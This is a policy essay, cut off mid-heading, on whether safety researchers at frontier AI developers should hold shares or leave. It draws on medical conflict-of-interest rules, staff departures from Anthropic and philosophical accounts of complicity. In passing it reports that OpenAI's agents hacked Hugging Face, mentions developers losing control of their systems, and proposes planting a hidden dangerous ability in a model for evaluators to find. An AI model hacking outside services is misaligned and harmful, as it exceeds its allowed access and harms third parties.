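Political donations are a more concrete test, because they cost the donor money and leave a public record. In the 2026 Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed Alex Bores, who supported states' right to pass AI safety laws. But the biggest donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026). Anthropic's staff gave in line with their executives. By March, the staff had donated $401,250 to campaigns supporting Bores and three other politicians, and the company had given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation.

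The OpenAI donations show that some employees will publicly oppose a senior executive. They are weaker evidence about the effect of equity, because safety rules might lower the value of OpenAI's shares but might also raise it if smaller rivals struggled to comply. The donations were also small. Even $1 million would be about 0.014% of the $7 billion that OpenAI reportedly paid staff and former staff for shares in the summer. A reader commenting on Transformer noted that Brockman and his wife had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI laws. Brockman later dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI group that some researchers had criticised, so the staff's objections may have had more effect than their donations.

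The donations by Anthropic's staff are harder to interpret, because employees who sincerely wanted regulation would have supported the same candidates as employees who wanted to help their company.

All of these cases involve people who acted. Suppose 300 researchers at a company privately think that it should hold back its next model, and 15 say so in public. The other 285 may be less certain, may prefer to argue internally or may be protecting their shares, and outsiders can't tell which. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but express fear in private, according to the translation in 华尔街见闻. He thought they did this to seem reasonable, and he didn't mention their equity. Owning shares may also have led other researchers to believe that the model is safe, and the 300 wouldn't include them.

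Finding out how much equity matters would require comparing people with and without shares who have similar jobs and evidence. The end of the lock-up at Anthropic may allow a rough comparison, but the people who sell first may be those already most worried about the company.

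## The case for managing financial ties instead of banning them

People who favour managing financial ties would make rules without waiting for such a comparison. They would assess how much harm each tie could do and choose the mildest rule that deals with that harm. Medicine has the longest experience of this approach. Doctors have argued about it since the 1980s, because drug companies fund much of the research on their own drugs and pay many of the experts who advise on using them.

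### The Institute of Medicine's test

The Institute of Medicine published its test in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of its 2009 report. The test consists of six questions based on Thompson's points, three about how likely undue influence is and three about how much harm it could do.

The table applies them to two imaginary employees of the same frontier developer, who each earn $550,000 a year and own $2 million of its shares. One signs off releases, deciding whether a model's test results are good enough for it to go on sale. The other does basic research on how models store information, and publishes the results with the code.

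| Question | Signs off releases | Does basic research |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the financial interest? | More than three years' pay | More than three years' pay |
| How long and close is the relationship? | Daily work over several years | Daily work over several years |
| How much discretion does the person have? | A lot, because there is no agreed limit on risk | Some, mainly in what to study and how to describe it |
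| What is at stake? | Public safety | Sound knowledge about models |
| How many people could a bad judgement affect? | Everyone the model could harm | Mostly other researchers |
| Who checks the work? | Managers who also own shares | Anyone who runs the code |

The two researchers own the same shares, so the first two answers match. The other four make the conflict much more serious for the one who signs off on releases. The last answer matters a great deal because a manager with $10 million in shares doesn't meet the report's standard for reviewers. Under that standard, a review counts as a safeguard only if the reviewers are effective, independent and free of conflicts themselves.

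Most conflict-of-interest policies combine disclosure, a ban on certain relationships and management of the rest, according to the National Academies. Disclosure is probably enough for basic researchers. If a paper states that its author owns shares in an AI company, readers know to check the work more closely and can rerun the analysis.

Disclosure is much less useful for the person who signs off releases, because the public can't repeat that judgement to check it. The consumer group Public Citizen made a similar point in its *Presentation to the IOM Committee on Conflict of Interest*, saying that disclosure leaves readers to work out what an expert's $50,000 stake in a drug company means for the expert's advice. Lexchin (2026), in *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, argues that declarations of interest have little chance of doing any good in medicine,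 and prefers restrictions and bans.

Recusal doesn't suit this job either. It works for a judge who owns shares in one company and hears cases about hundreds. But the researcher would have to stand aside from every release, and the colleague who took over would probably own shares too.

The remaining options are outside oversight or a ban on holding shares. Drug trials often have an independent board that monitors safety during the trial, and a developer could give a similar board the final say on releases. Without such a board, the person who signs off on releases would have to sell their shares and take their pay in cash. For this job, the test leads to roughly the rule Scholl proposed, but the basic researcher can keep their shares.

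The test also takes into account the benefits of a tie. The committee thought a medical centre might, in exceptional cases, let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial, because the scientist may be needed to make sure doctors use the product safely. The same reasoning supports letting a developer's own staff test its models, since they know them best, but it doesn't justify paying those staff in shares, which add nothing to their knowledge.

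A person's answers to the test can change even if their holdings don't. For example, the basic researcher might invent a way to detect when a model is lying. If the company starts to rely on that method in release decisions, it would need to apply the test to the researcher again, because an inflated estimate of the method's accuracy could endanger the public.

### The critics of strict rules

Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist and a correspondent for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued in three articles there in 2015 that medicine had become too hostile to industry. She wanted doctors to weigh what they lose as well as what they gain when researchers and companies stop working together, but she didn't want to end oversight.

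Her first article, quoted at length in a sympathetic blog post, *“Reconnecting the Dots — Reinterpreting Industry–Physician Relations” Provides A Balanced Look* (Policy & Medicine, 2015), describes a dispute over cholesterol guidelines. In November 2013 a US committee issued guidelines that made many more people candidates for statins, which lower cholesterol. Two critics wrote in the *New York Times* that the drug industry would benefit most, and seven of the committee's 15 members had current or past ties to the industry. But members with current ties could not vote, an outside contractor had chosen the studies, and most statins were available as generics. The critics had relied on a paper that exaggerated the drugs' side effects and was later corrected, yet nobody in the press questioned their credibility.

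The case is a good reason to look at how a panel manages its financial ties before dismissing its work. It also sets a high standard, because a frontier developer that wanted the same defence would have to stop shareholders from voting on releases and let an outsider choose the evidence.

In testimony to a US Senate committee, the Harvard haematologist Thomas Stossel listed more than 40 kinds of drug, device and test that companies had brought to patients since 1967 with help from academic doctors (Stossel 2009, *Written Testimony*). He compared these with 13 named scandals and 23 recalls that people had blamed on financial conflicts. He agreed that some of the scandals were reprehensible, but argued that they were few compared with the benefits and that critics kept retelling the same stories. He also cited the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, which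 banned its scientists from paid consulting for industry. He said an investigation had found few violations and no damage, while the ban hurt morale and recruitment.

Counting cases is a weak way to measure harm, because one case can outweigh all the others. Stossel's list does not name the painkiller Vioxx. In 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a study of Vioxx by authors with ties to its manufacturer, Merck. They failed to report three heart attacks among patients taking the drug. Tens of millions of people took Vioxx, and it probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks, according to The New Republic's *There's More Than One Kind of Conflict of Interest in Medical Research*. The worst accident with an advanced AI model could do even more harm, so a short list of past scandals would be a poor measure of the danger.

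In a critique quoted in Mad in America's *Critical Responses Mount as Influential Medical Journal Downplays Conflicts of Interest* (2015), critics also accused Rosenbaum and her supporters of assuming that collaboration was beneficial while demanding rigorous proof before anyone regulated it. In the introduction to the National Academies' *Conflict of Interest* (2009), the Institute of Medicine's committee admitted that the evidence for conflict-of-interest policies was "not strong". It added that the drawbacks of rules, such as a lost grant, are immediate and easy to see, while the benefits are spread over many patients and hard to trace.

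### Whether rules presume guilt

Stossel called "conflict of interest" a ploy for attacking the motives of opponents one can't beat on substance. He thought the term was useful only for people with political or judicial power, which doctors don't have. Even by that standard, the term arguably applies to someone who decides whether to release a dangerous model, because that decision affects millions of people who never agreed to the risk.

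Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell (2015), three former senior editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, answered Rosenbaum in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. In *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, they wrote that the rules accuse nobody of corruption and exist because editors and readers can't tell which authors money has influenced. Judges step aside from cases in which they have a financial interest, and the editors saw no reason why such a rule should insult doctors more than judges. The Institute of Medicine's committee went further and argued that the rules protect people's privacy, since the alternative would be an intrusive investigation of their motives.

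The rules are also meant to keep the public's confidence, whether or not anyone is biased. Arnold Relman, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote in 1980 that confidence in doctors would depend on whether the public saw them as disinterested. Rosenbaum (2015), in *Understanding Bias*, observes that Relman seemed as concerned about appearance as about reality. But appearance has practical effects when a decision is close and outsiders can't check it.

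Rosenbaum answers that suspicion also does harm. She told IRB Advisor, in *The Doc Who Kicked the Hornet’s Nest*, that the attacks on the statin guidelines prompted her to write the series, because patients who think doctors are recommending a drug for money may refuse to take it. Similarly, if the person who finds an AI model safe owns shares, people might ignore the finding even when it is correct. Rosenbaum would ask the public to be less suspicious, while the former editors would choose people who give it less cause for suspicion. A developer can choose such people fairly quickly but has little control over how suspicious the public is.

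### Money and other motives

In her second article, Rosenbaum argues that tiredness, ambition, ideology and the memory of a patient who died all bias doctors. Researchers can't randomly assign doctors to want tenure or stock returns, so nobody knows which motive distorts judgement most. Regulators concentrate on money because they can count it. Thomas makes a similar claim about Anthropic, where he says friends and colleagues sway people far more than equity does.

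*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) recounts a 2005 Scottish court case that took this argument to an extreme. A lifelong smoker had sued Imperial Tobacco, and the judge considered the company's well-paid expert witnesses less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones. An AI company could similarly argue that a critic who owns no shares but has campaigned against it for ten years is more biased than the experts it pays.

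Rosenbaum adds that a panel that excludes everyone with ties to industry may fill up with people who chose not to work with industry because they disliked it. She cites a survey of the boards that approve medical research, in which bias against industry was more common than bias in favour of it. In AI, a panel that excluded everyone who had ever worked for a frontier developer would probably have a larger share of people who think such work is wrong. Excluding only those who still own shares would avoid much of this problem, because former employees could sell their shares and then serve.

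Bero and Grundy reply that having an interest is different from having a conflict of interest, and that treating every belief and ambition as a conflict makes real conflicts harder to manage. Three *BMJ* editors, Loder, Brizzell and Godlee, argue in *Revisiting the commercial-academic interface in medical journals* (2015) that the existence of other biases is no reason to worry less about money. The Institute of Medicine's committee argued that money is easier to measure and regulate fairly, and that many financial ties are optional, while other conflicts come with the job. It did not claim that money corrupts more than ambition does.

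The last point is the strongest. A safety researcher can sell their shares at an employer's request without losing any expertise, but an employer can't ask them to give up their wish to be good at their job or their opinion of how dangerous AI is, which may come from years of study.

### Where the two sides agree

The former editors accepted that collaboration between universities and companies can speed medical progress. They would allow research funding and genuine consulting but end gifts, speakers' fees and payments for putting one's name on an article someone else wrote. They also thought that people who develop a product and earn royalties from it should not evaluate it. Rosenbaum largely agrees. In the *IRB Advisor* interview, she accepted that scientists should usually not test their own treatments on people, since the wish for success can cloud judgement even when no money is involved.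 Exceptions might include a disease so rare that one doctor treats the only 12 patients.

Loder and colleagues would apply the same idea more widely by separating the people who produce evidence from those who appraise it. Vikas Saini, who runs a health care think tank, told the Canadian Medical Association Journal that the rules should depend on the stage of the work. He was comfortable with companies and doctors developing an idea together, but not with a company helping to design the decisive trial of a drug that could earn it hundreds of millions of dollars.

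A frontier developer could let employees who own shares build tests, run them and report the results, while someone with no stake decides whether the results justify a release. Those employees could still influence the results through how they design the tests, but the company would keep their expertise without letting them make the final decision.

### Whether enough experts have no ties

The most practical objection to a ban is that nearly all the best-informed people in a small field have ties. Companies want to hire the best researchers, so a panel that excludes people with ties may, in Rosenbaum's words, "lose the people who know the most". *Conflicted Scientists* (McComas et al., 2005) calls this the "shared pool" dilemma, because companies and government committees draw on the same experts.

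The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2008) that FDA staff and former committee members generally agreed that the FDA and industry wanted the same leading experts. But the FDA relied heavily on word of mouth to find them, and a wider search might have eased the shortage of experts.

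A study commissioned by the FDA, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta's *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (2007), found that more experienced members were more likely to have needed a waiver, which let them serve despite a financial conflict. The median interest among those with waivers was $14,500. But members' expertise was unrelated to the total size of their financial interests, according to FDAnews' *Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest May Be Unavoidable*. This suggests that the FDA could have excluded the people with the largest stakes without losing its best advisers. Public interest groups that reanalysed the data went further and said the agency could easily find qualified experts with no conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007).

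In the 1990s, the *New England Journal of Medicine* refused editorials and review articles from anyone with a relevant conflict of interest. Kassirer (2011), in *What the New England Journal of Medicine did*, recalls that the editors sometimes had to go a long way down their list of possible authors but "never had to compromise" on expertise. Kassirer was defending his own policy, and a journal needs only one author for each article. France had more trouble in 2011, when the head of its drug safety agency refused to publish advice on antibiotics because several of the experts had ties to drug companies. Almost 40 members of the working group then resigned, which delayed the advice, according to *New drug regulations in France* (2013). The agency might have avoided this by checking for ties before the experts did the work.

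Experts without financial ties may be harder to find in AI than in medicine, because the field is younger and much of the knowledge about the newest models stays inside the companies. To test whether there is a shortage, researchers could start by listing everyone who has published tests of dangerous abilities in frontier models and asking each about shares, fees, grants and job offers. If 160 out of 200 had ties, the remaining 40 could easily fill a ten-person panel to review release decisions, but they could not staff testing teams for every developer.

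A second study could check whether people with ties are better at the work. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden dangerous ability, then give teams with and without ties the same access and two weeks to find it. Medicine has no easy equivalent, because nobody knows in advance which treatment guideline is correct. If both groups found the ability equally often, the shortage argument would be much weaker. If the teams without ties found it half as often, a strict rule would seriously weaken evaluations. The experiment would measure skill but not bias, because finding a planted ability wouldn't lower the value of anyone's shares.

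The argument also assumes that experts can't or won't give up their ties. A developer could test this by advertising the job of signing off releases at a good cash salary, on condition that whoever takes it sells their shares in the company. Most of Anthropic's employees could not meet that condition before spring 2027, but after that the company could find out how many of its best people would accept.

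## The case for leaving the companies altogether

An employee who sold their shares and worked only for cash would still be helping a frontier developer release its next model. Some critics think this is the real problem and that no change in pay can fix it. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, took this view in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, an October 2026 open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

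Three people had left Anthropic shortly before. Joe Benton left its safety team in late August and planned to join METR. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a team building internal research tools, quit around the same time. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September after four months at Anthropic.

They argue that the work speeds up a dangerous race, that staying distorts what people believe, and that leaving makes a warning more credible. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Bengio asks the most of people. Coxon urged researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", and Zarkesh thinks Anthropic could still do a lot of good if it questioned some of its beliefs.

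### Whether the work speeds up a dangerous race

Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with getting the next model ready to ship. He also rejects each company's claim that it must win the race because no other company would use the technology morally.

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, applies the charge to Anthropic. Zarkesh says the company was at first unsure whether to make models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see faster progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh believes this put pressure on OpenAI and Google to do the same and helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on the output of Anthropic's, a technique called distillation.

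Benton blames competition more than any one company. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that every frontier developer underinvests in safety because falling behind would do it too much harm. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Benton thinks Anthropic avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck.

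Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. But his main objection is that racing towards superintelligence is irresponsible, even if a company follows all of its own rules.

The claim about speed applies much better to some jobs than to others. Coxon worked on pretraining and Zarkesh on teaching models to use computers, so both were making the models more capable. Benton was trying to make them safer, so his departure may have slowed safety work instead.

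A rough calculation shows why it is hard to settle whether safety researchers should leave. Suppose Anthropic brings superintelligence forward by six months, or about 50 minutes for each of its 5,300 employees. If every extra year of preparation lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, 50 minutes would lower it by about one in a million, which is equivalent to some 7,600 lives. To justify staying, an average employee would have to reduce the risk by at least that much through their work, or by less if the company would replace them. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so a researcher who wants to stay can easily believe that their work achieves it.

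### How staying affects what people believe

Bengio says he made this kind of mistake himself. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, he realized the technology was much further along than he had assumed, and he began working to reduce its risks.

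Bengio's candid admission is better evidence that the problem exists than that leaving the companies would solve it. He was a university professor during those years, and he blames his attachment to the work, not his pay. A researcher who leaves Anthropic to study AI elsewhere could remain just as attached to the work.

Zarkesh describes a distortion that comes more directly from the employer. Anthropic justifies building frontier models largely by arguing that it can't trust others to lead. That justification weakens as its employees think better of OpenAI, which gives them a reason to think badly of it. People who see themselves as altruists also find it very painful to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh had doubts before quitting but only recognized the extent of this motivated reasoning afterwards. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI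 and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

This account fits the evidence better than the idea that AI companies make their staff complacent about AI. Benton describes many former colleagues as terrified, and Samuel Marks had written that senior employees tend to worry more. Fear of AI may strengthen the distortion, since someone who thinks the technology could kill everyone will be especially anxious to keep it away from a rival they distrust. In a *Time* interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon also described an atmosphere of resignation, in which people had accepted that the race was happening and tried to do their own part as safely as they could.

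The conclusions people reach after leaving deserve some caution. Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations over three months with employees of other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and may have escaped one group's bias or partly taken on another's. People who have given up a well-paid job also want to believe they were right to do so.

A survey could help separate these explanations by asking Anthropic's employees every year, including after they leave, how likely OpenAI is to keep an agreement to slow down. The most useful answers would come from people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job in another city. If their trust in OpenAI rose much more than that of colleagues who stayed, Zarkesh would probably be right about the effect of working at Anthropic.

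### What leaving adds to a warning

Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests, and Coxon left after four. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answers the common suspicion that warnings about extinction are marketing. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

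However, Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so his criticism of Anthropic might have benefited him financially. But he criticised both companies, and OpenAI more sharply in one respect. In his resignation statement, which Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well.

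Zarkesh had worked at Anthropic for nearly two years and so presumably has vested shares. Zarkesh's letter came out on 26 November, a week after the listing, when a fall in the share price would have reduced their value. Coxon's warning is credible because he gave up a financial interest in Anthropic, and Zarkesh's is credible partly because it went against a financial interest in the company. Both also stopped depending on Anthropic for their salary.

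Leaving also has a drawback, because a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date. When Evan Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon's warning, they could still see what Anthropic was doing. Benton moved to METR partly to get around this problem. He argues that politicians are unlikely to restrain AI while the public can't see what happens inside the companies, and that a developer could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. At METR he can press for access and report what he finds, though METR depends on the developers for that access.

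Bengio has an interest of his own in persuading people to leave. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October 2026, and Bengio writes that it now lacks time and people. LawZero has no shareholders, but the letter is also a recruitment appeal. That is a reason to look more closely at his claim that LawZero is on a path to controllable AI, though it doesn't weaken his criticism of the companies.

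### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith had answered most of these objections ten months earlier, when he explained his move to Anthropic. He conceded that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to try. He thought the only viable justification for trying was that someone else might build it anyway.

He still believed that Anthropic did more good than harm. A frontier developer can study the most advanced models, publish what it learns, demonstrate the models' dangerous behaviour and argue for regulation with unusual authority. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, although he recognised that this depends on what its employees would be doing instead. He was less confident in this judgement than he wanted to be.

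Carlsmith's decision did not rest on it, however. Someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever it is doing. But one person's work can have the opposite effect, and Carlsmith thought some safety researchers he knew were right to work at companies he considered worse than Anthropic. Whether such work is morally permissible, even if it does good, is a separate question about complicity.

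Carlsmith also disagreed that people who want to slow AI down should always work from outside. He argued that a slowdown gives people more time, and someone has to use that time to learn how to make advanced models safe. To protect his freedom to speak, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his own work there. He would treat serious limits on his public writing as a strong reason to leave.

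Anthropic already employed a large share of the people who work on AI safety, however, and he accepted that he was adding to this concentration. He was also wary of any case for Anthropic that depended on the company doing the right thing even if that crippled its business. Those who left doubt that it would. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it seemed to take before the company would risk falling behind.

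### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier raises standards for everyone, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

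Amodei admits a tension in this strategy, because leading the field gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds the field up. He thinks Anthropic has handled this imperfectly but well enough to justify the approach, and says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

In October Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He listed steps that had cost the company money, including its support for a California AI safety law, strict safeguards against biological weapons and a delay to its Mythos model. Calvin had listed evidence on the other side, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power and the removal of the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei said the company needed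 the flexibility.

His list is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will pay for safety, but it is little evidence about whether rivals follow. The blog post *Two Anthropics* points out that other developers may have adopted similar safety frameworks because they faced the same pressure from regulators.

A practice that no law requires would be a better test of the theory. In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). If OpenAI and Google had soon done the same because candidates asked about it, that would have supported the theory. But a White House accord has since called for similar steps across the industry, so if they do the same now, it will be hard to tell whether candidates or the accord prompted them.

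Zarkesh doubts that setting an example achieves much while rival companies don't trust one another (EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, 2026). OpenAI, a rival lab, set an example itself by publishing figures on how well its models predict text, which developers usually guard closely. Zarkesh praises the company for doing so without any promise that others would do the same.

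### What happened after the departures

If the people who left are right, we would expect Anthropic to abandon safety commitments when they require serious sacrifices, whereas Amodei's view implies that it will make those sacrifices and its rivals will gradually follow. Anthropic removed its commitment to stop before these departures, which supports the first prediction.

Events since September give more support to the second, at least for Anthropic's own conduct. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators and has moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei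 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for these decisions.

Six weeks is far less than the many years of slowdown that Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues it would take to make the risk very small. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that an agreement with China would probably be needed too.

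It is also unclear whether the departures contributed to the change. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's posts and that the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown within days. But Amodei gave other reasons for his call: the growing use of AI to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. In July, before any of the three left, more than 1,300 employees had also asked for ways to slow development.

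There is less evidence about what happens to the safety work people leave behind. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned earlier in 2026. In a farewell letter described in Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*, he listed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism among the work he had helped put into use. Amodei was still citing strong biological safeguards in October, so this work seems to have survived Sharma's departure.

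Unfinished research may be more fragile. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned, and within days the company broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. The departures may not have caused the team's decline, since Leike said it had already been struggling to get enough computing power. To measure how a departure affects safety research, researchers would need to know each safety team's size and computing power before and after it.

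## Whether being paid or holding shares makes someone complicit

People who urge researchers to leave the frontier developers often assume that anyone who works for one shares the blame for the danger it creates. Some critics would say the same of its shareholders. Philosophers disagree about what kind of connection to someone else's wrong makes a person complicit in it.

In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), which summarizes their book, the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin distinguish complicity from committing a wrong together. An accomplice contributes to a wrong that another person, the principal, commits. When five people rob a bank together, each is a robber, including the driver. Someone who pardons them years later has no part in the robbery. If executives recklessly release a dangerous AI model, they are the principals. It is harder to say whether the company's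 safety staff, outside evaluators and shareholders are accomplices.

### Helping to bring the wrong about

The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that people are complicit in a wrong only if they causally contribute to it. In his view, principals and accomplices both change what happens, but accomplices do so through the principal. For example, a man who pays a hitman to kill his enemy causes the death, though only the hitman kills the enemy.

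Help can make someone complicit even if the wrongdoer didn't need it. Suppose a burglar forces a window with a borrowed crowbar but could easily have got in another way. The lender is still an accomplice because the crowbar helped. If the burglar leaves the crowbar in the van, the lender has only tried to help, which may be wrong but isn't complicity.

On this account, a safety researcher whose tests allow a release contributes to it, even if a colleague could have run the same tests a day later. Writing a report that nobody reads doesn't count as contributing. Because the contribution comes from the work, it makes little difference whether the company pays for it in cash or shares. However, accepting shares also contributes something, because an employee who takes $1 million in shares instead of cash leaves the company with $1 million more to spend on computing power.

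Gardner also thought that people can become accomplices by failing to prevent a wrong. This happens less often than one might expect, because most people are much better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. But a researcher who knows that a model is dangerous and an official who can block its release are both unusually well placed to prevent a wrong by others. Resigning would not clear a researcher who kept a crucial test result secret.

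Gardner treated profiting from a wrong as separate from complicity in it. If a government builds its roads with slave labour, a foreign company that later makes money from the cheap roads may be doing something wrong, but it did not help cause the slavery.

### Taking part in a joint project

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, was worried about harms that thousands of people produce together. If each person answers only for the difference they make, and nobody makes a noticeable difference, nobody answers for the harm. In *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) argues instead that "participation means implication", so people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, whatever difference they make.

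To take part, someone has to act with the idea of doing their share towards a collective end, but they don't have to want that end. Smith (2014) explains in *Does Kutz’s Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?* that an employee who cares only about her own job and salary can still take part in her company's project.

*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) describes two of Kutz's examples that come close to the position of safety staff. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer has doubts about this but keeps working with the company, and Kutz considers that enough for complicity. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does research in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says that she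 only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work there makes no sense apart from the larger project.

A researcher at a frontier developer might similarly say that they only study how models store information. On Kutz's account, this is a poor defence if the company funds the research because the work helps it build and sell better models.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they easily separate their own work from their employer's aims. She would instead ask whether a person's description of their job is consistent with the rules and standards that define their professional role.

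This works well for safety teams, because outsiders can learn more about a job than about the intentions of the person doing it. Suppose one team can block a release, and the company promotes its members for finding serious dangers. Another team can't block a release, and its members get a bonus when every model passes its tests on schedule. Members of the first team can coherently say that their job is to restrain the company, but members of the second can't, even if they sincerely believe it.

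Kutz's account explains why a large group can't escape blame by dividing up the work, but it also implicates many people. For example, it includes a cook in Anthropic's canteen, who knowingly does a job that keeps the company running. Kutz can reply that accountability varies with a person's role, but the cook would still be accountable to some degree.

Gardner thought that Kutz had given up on causation too quickly, and we can account for tiny contributions without giving it up. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, discusses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's idea that small acts can trigger large effects. If a shop reorders T-shirts from a sweatshop after every hundred sales, one customer in each hundred triggers the whole order and the other 99 trigger nothing.

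Work on AI may be similar. Anthropic's employees might bring superintelligence forward by an average of 50 minutes each without anyone's work ever moving the date by exactly that much. An employee with a 1 in 200 chance of bringing it forward by a week makes the same difference on average. Katz goes further in a paper on consumers, arguing that a purchase can contribute causally to a wrong even when the wrong would have happened without it.

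### Degrees of complicity

Gardner and Kutz mainly explain who is complicit. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, also try to work out how much blame an accomplice deserves. With letters standing for the four factors, their formula is:

pro tanto blameworthiness for an act of complicity = function of (B, R, C, P)

- B is the "badness of principal wrongdoing".
- R is the "responsibility for contributory act".
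- C is the "extent of contribution".
- P is the "extent of shared purpose with principal wrongdoer".

"Pro tanto" means as far as this act goes, before weighing anything that might be said in its favour.

Badness refers to the wrongful act, not to the character of the person who commits it. An accomplice can therefore deserve more blame than the principal. In one of the book's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam deserves more blame because Jim acted under duress.

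A person is responsible only if they acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, both that they were contributing and that what they contributed to was wrong. If any of these conditions is completely unmet, the person bears no blame.

The size of a contribution depends on how essential it was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether the person could have reversed it, among other things. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin makes an essential contribution. A back-up assassin who never fires makes a potentially essential one, because the first assassin might have missed.

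The blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives an algebraic version of the formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × P)

Suppose the badness of recklessly releasing a model is 1,000, and a fully responsible researcher's contribution is 0.01. If the researcher doesn't share the executives' purpose, their blame is 10. If the researcher owns shares and wants the release to go ahead partly for that reason, their shared purpose might be 2, which raises their blame to 12. Suppose the same company publishes a misleading advertisement with a badness of 10, and the researcher's contribution is again 0.01. Their blame is then 0.1 without the shared purpose and 2.1 with it.

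The scales are arbitrary, but the comparison depends on the structure of the equation. The equation multiplies a person's contribution by the badness of the wrong, but not their purpose. So in a catastrophe, what someone does matters much more than what they hope to gain, while in a minor wrong the motive can matter more.

It is also unclear how much wrongful purpose exists at AI companies for anyone to be complicit in. Almost nobody there wants to endanger the public. The closest they come is wanting to go ahead despite the danger, and someone who holds no shares may want that just as much because they are proud of the model.

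### Shareholders who only hold

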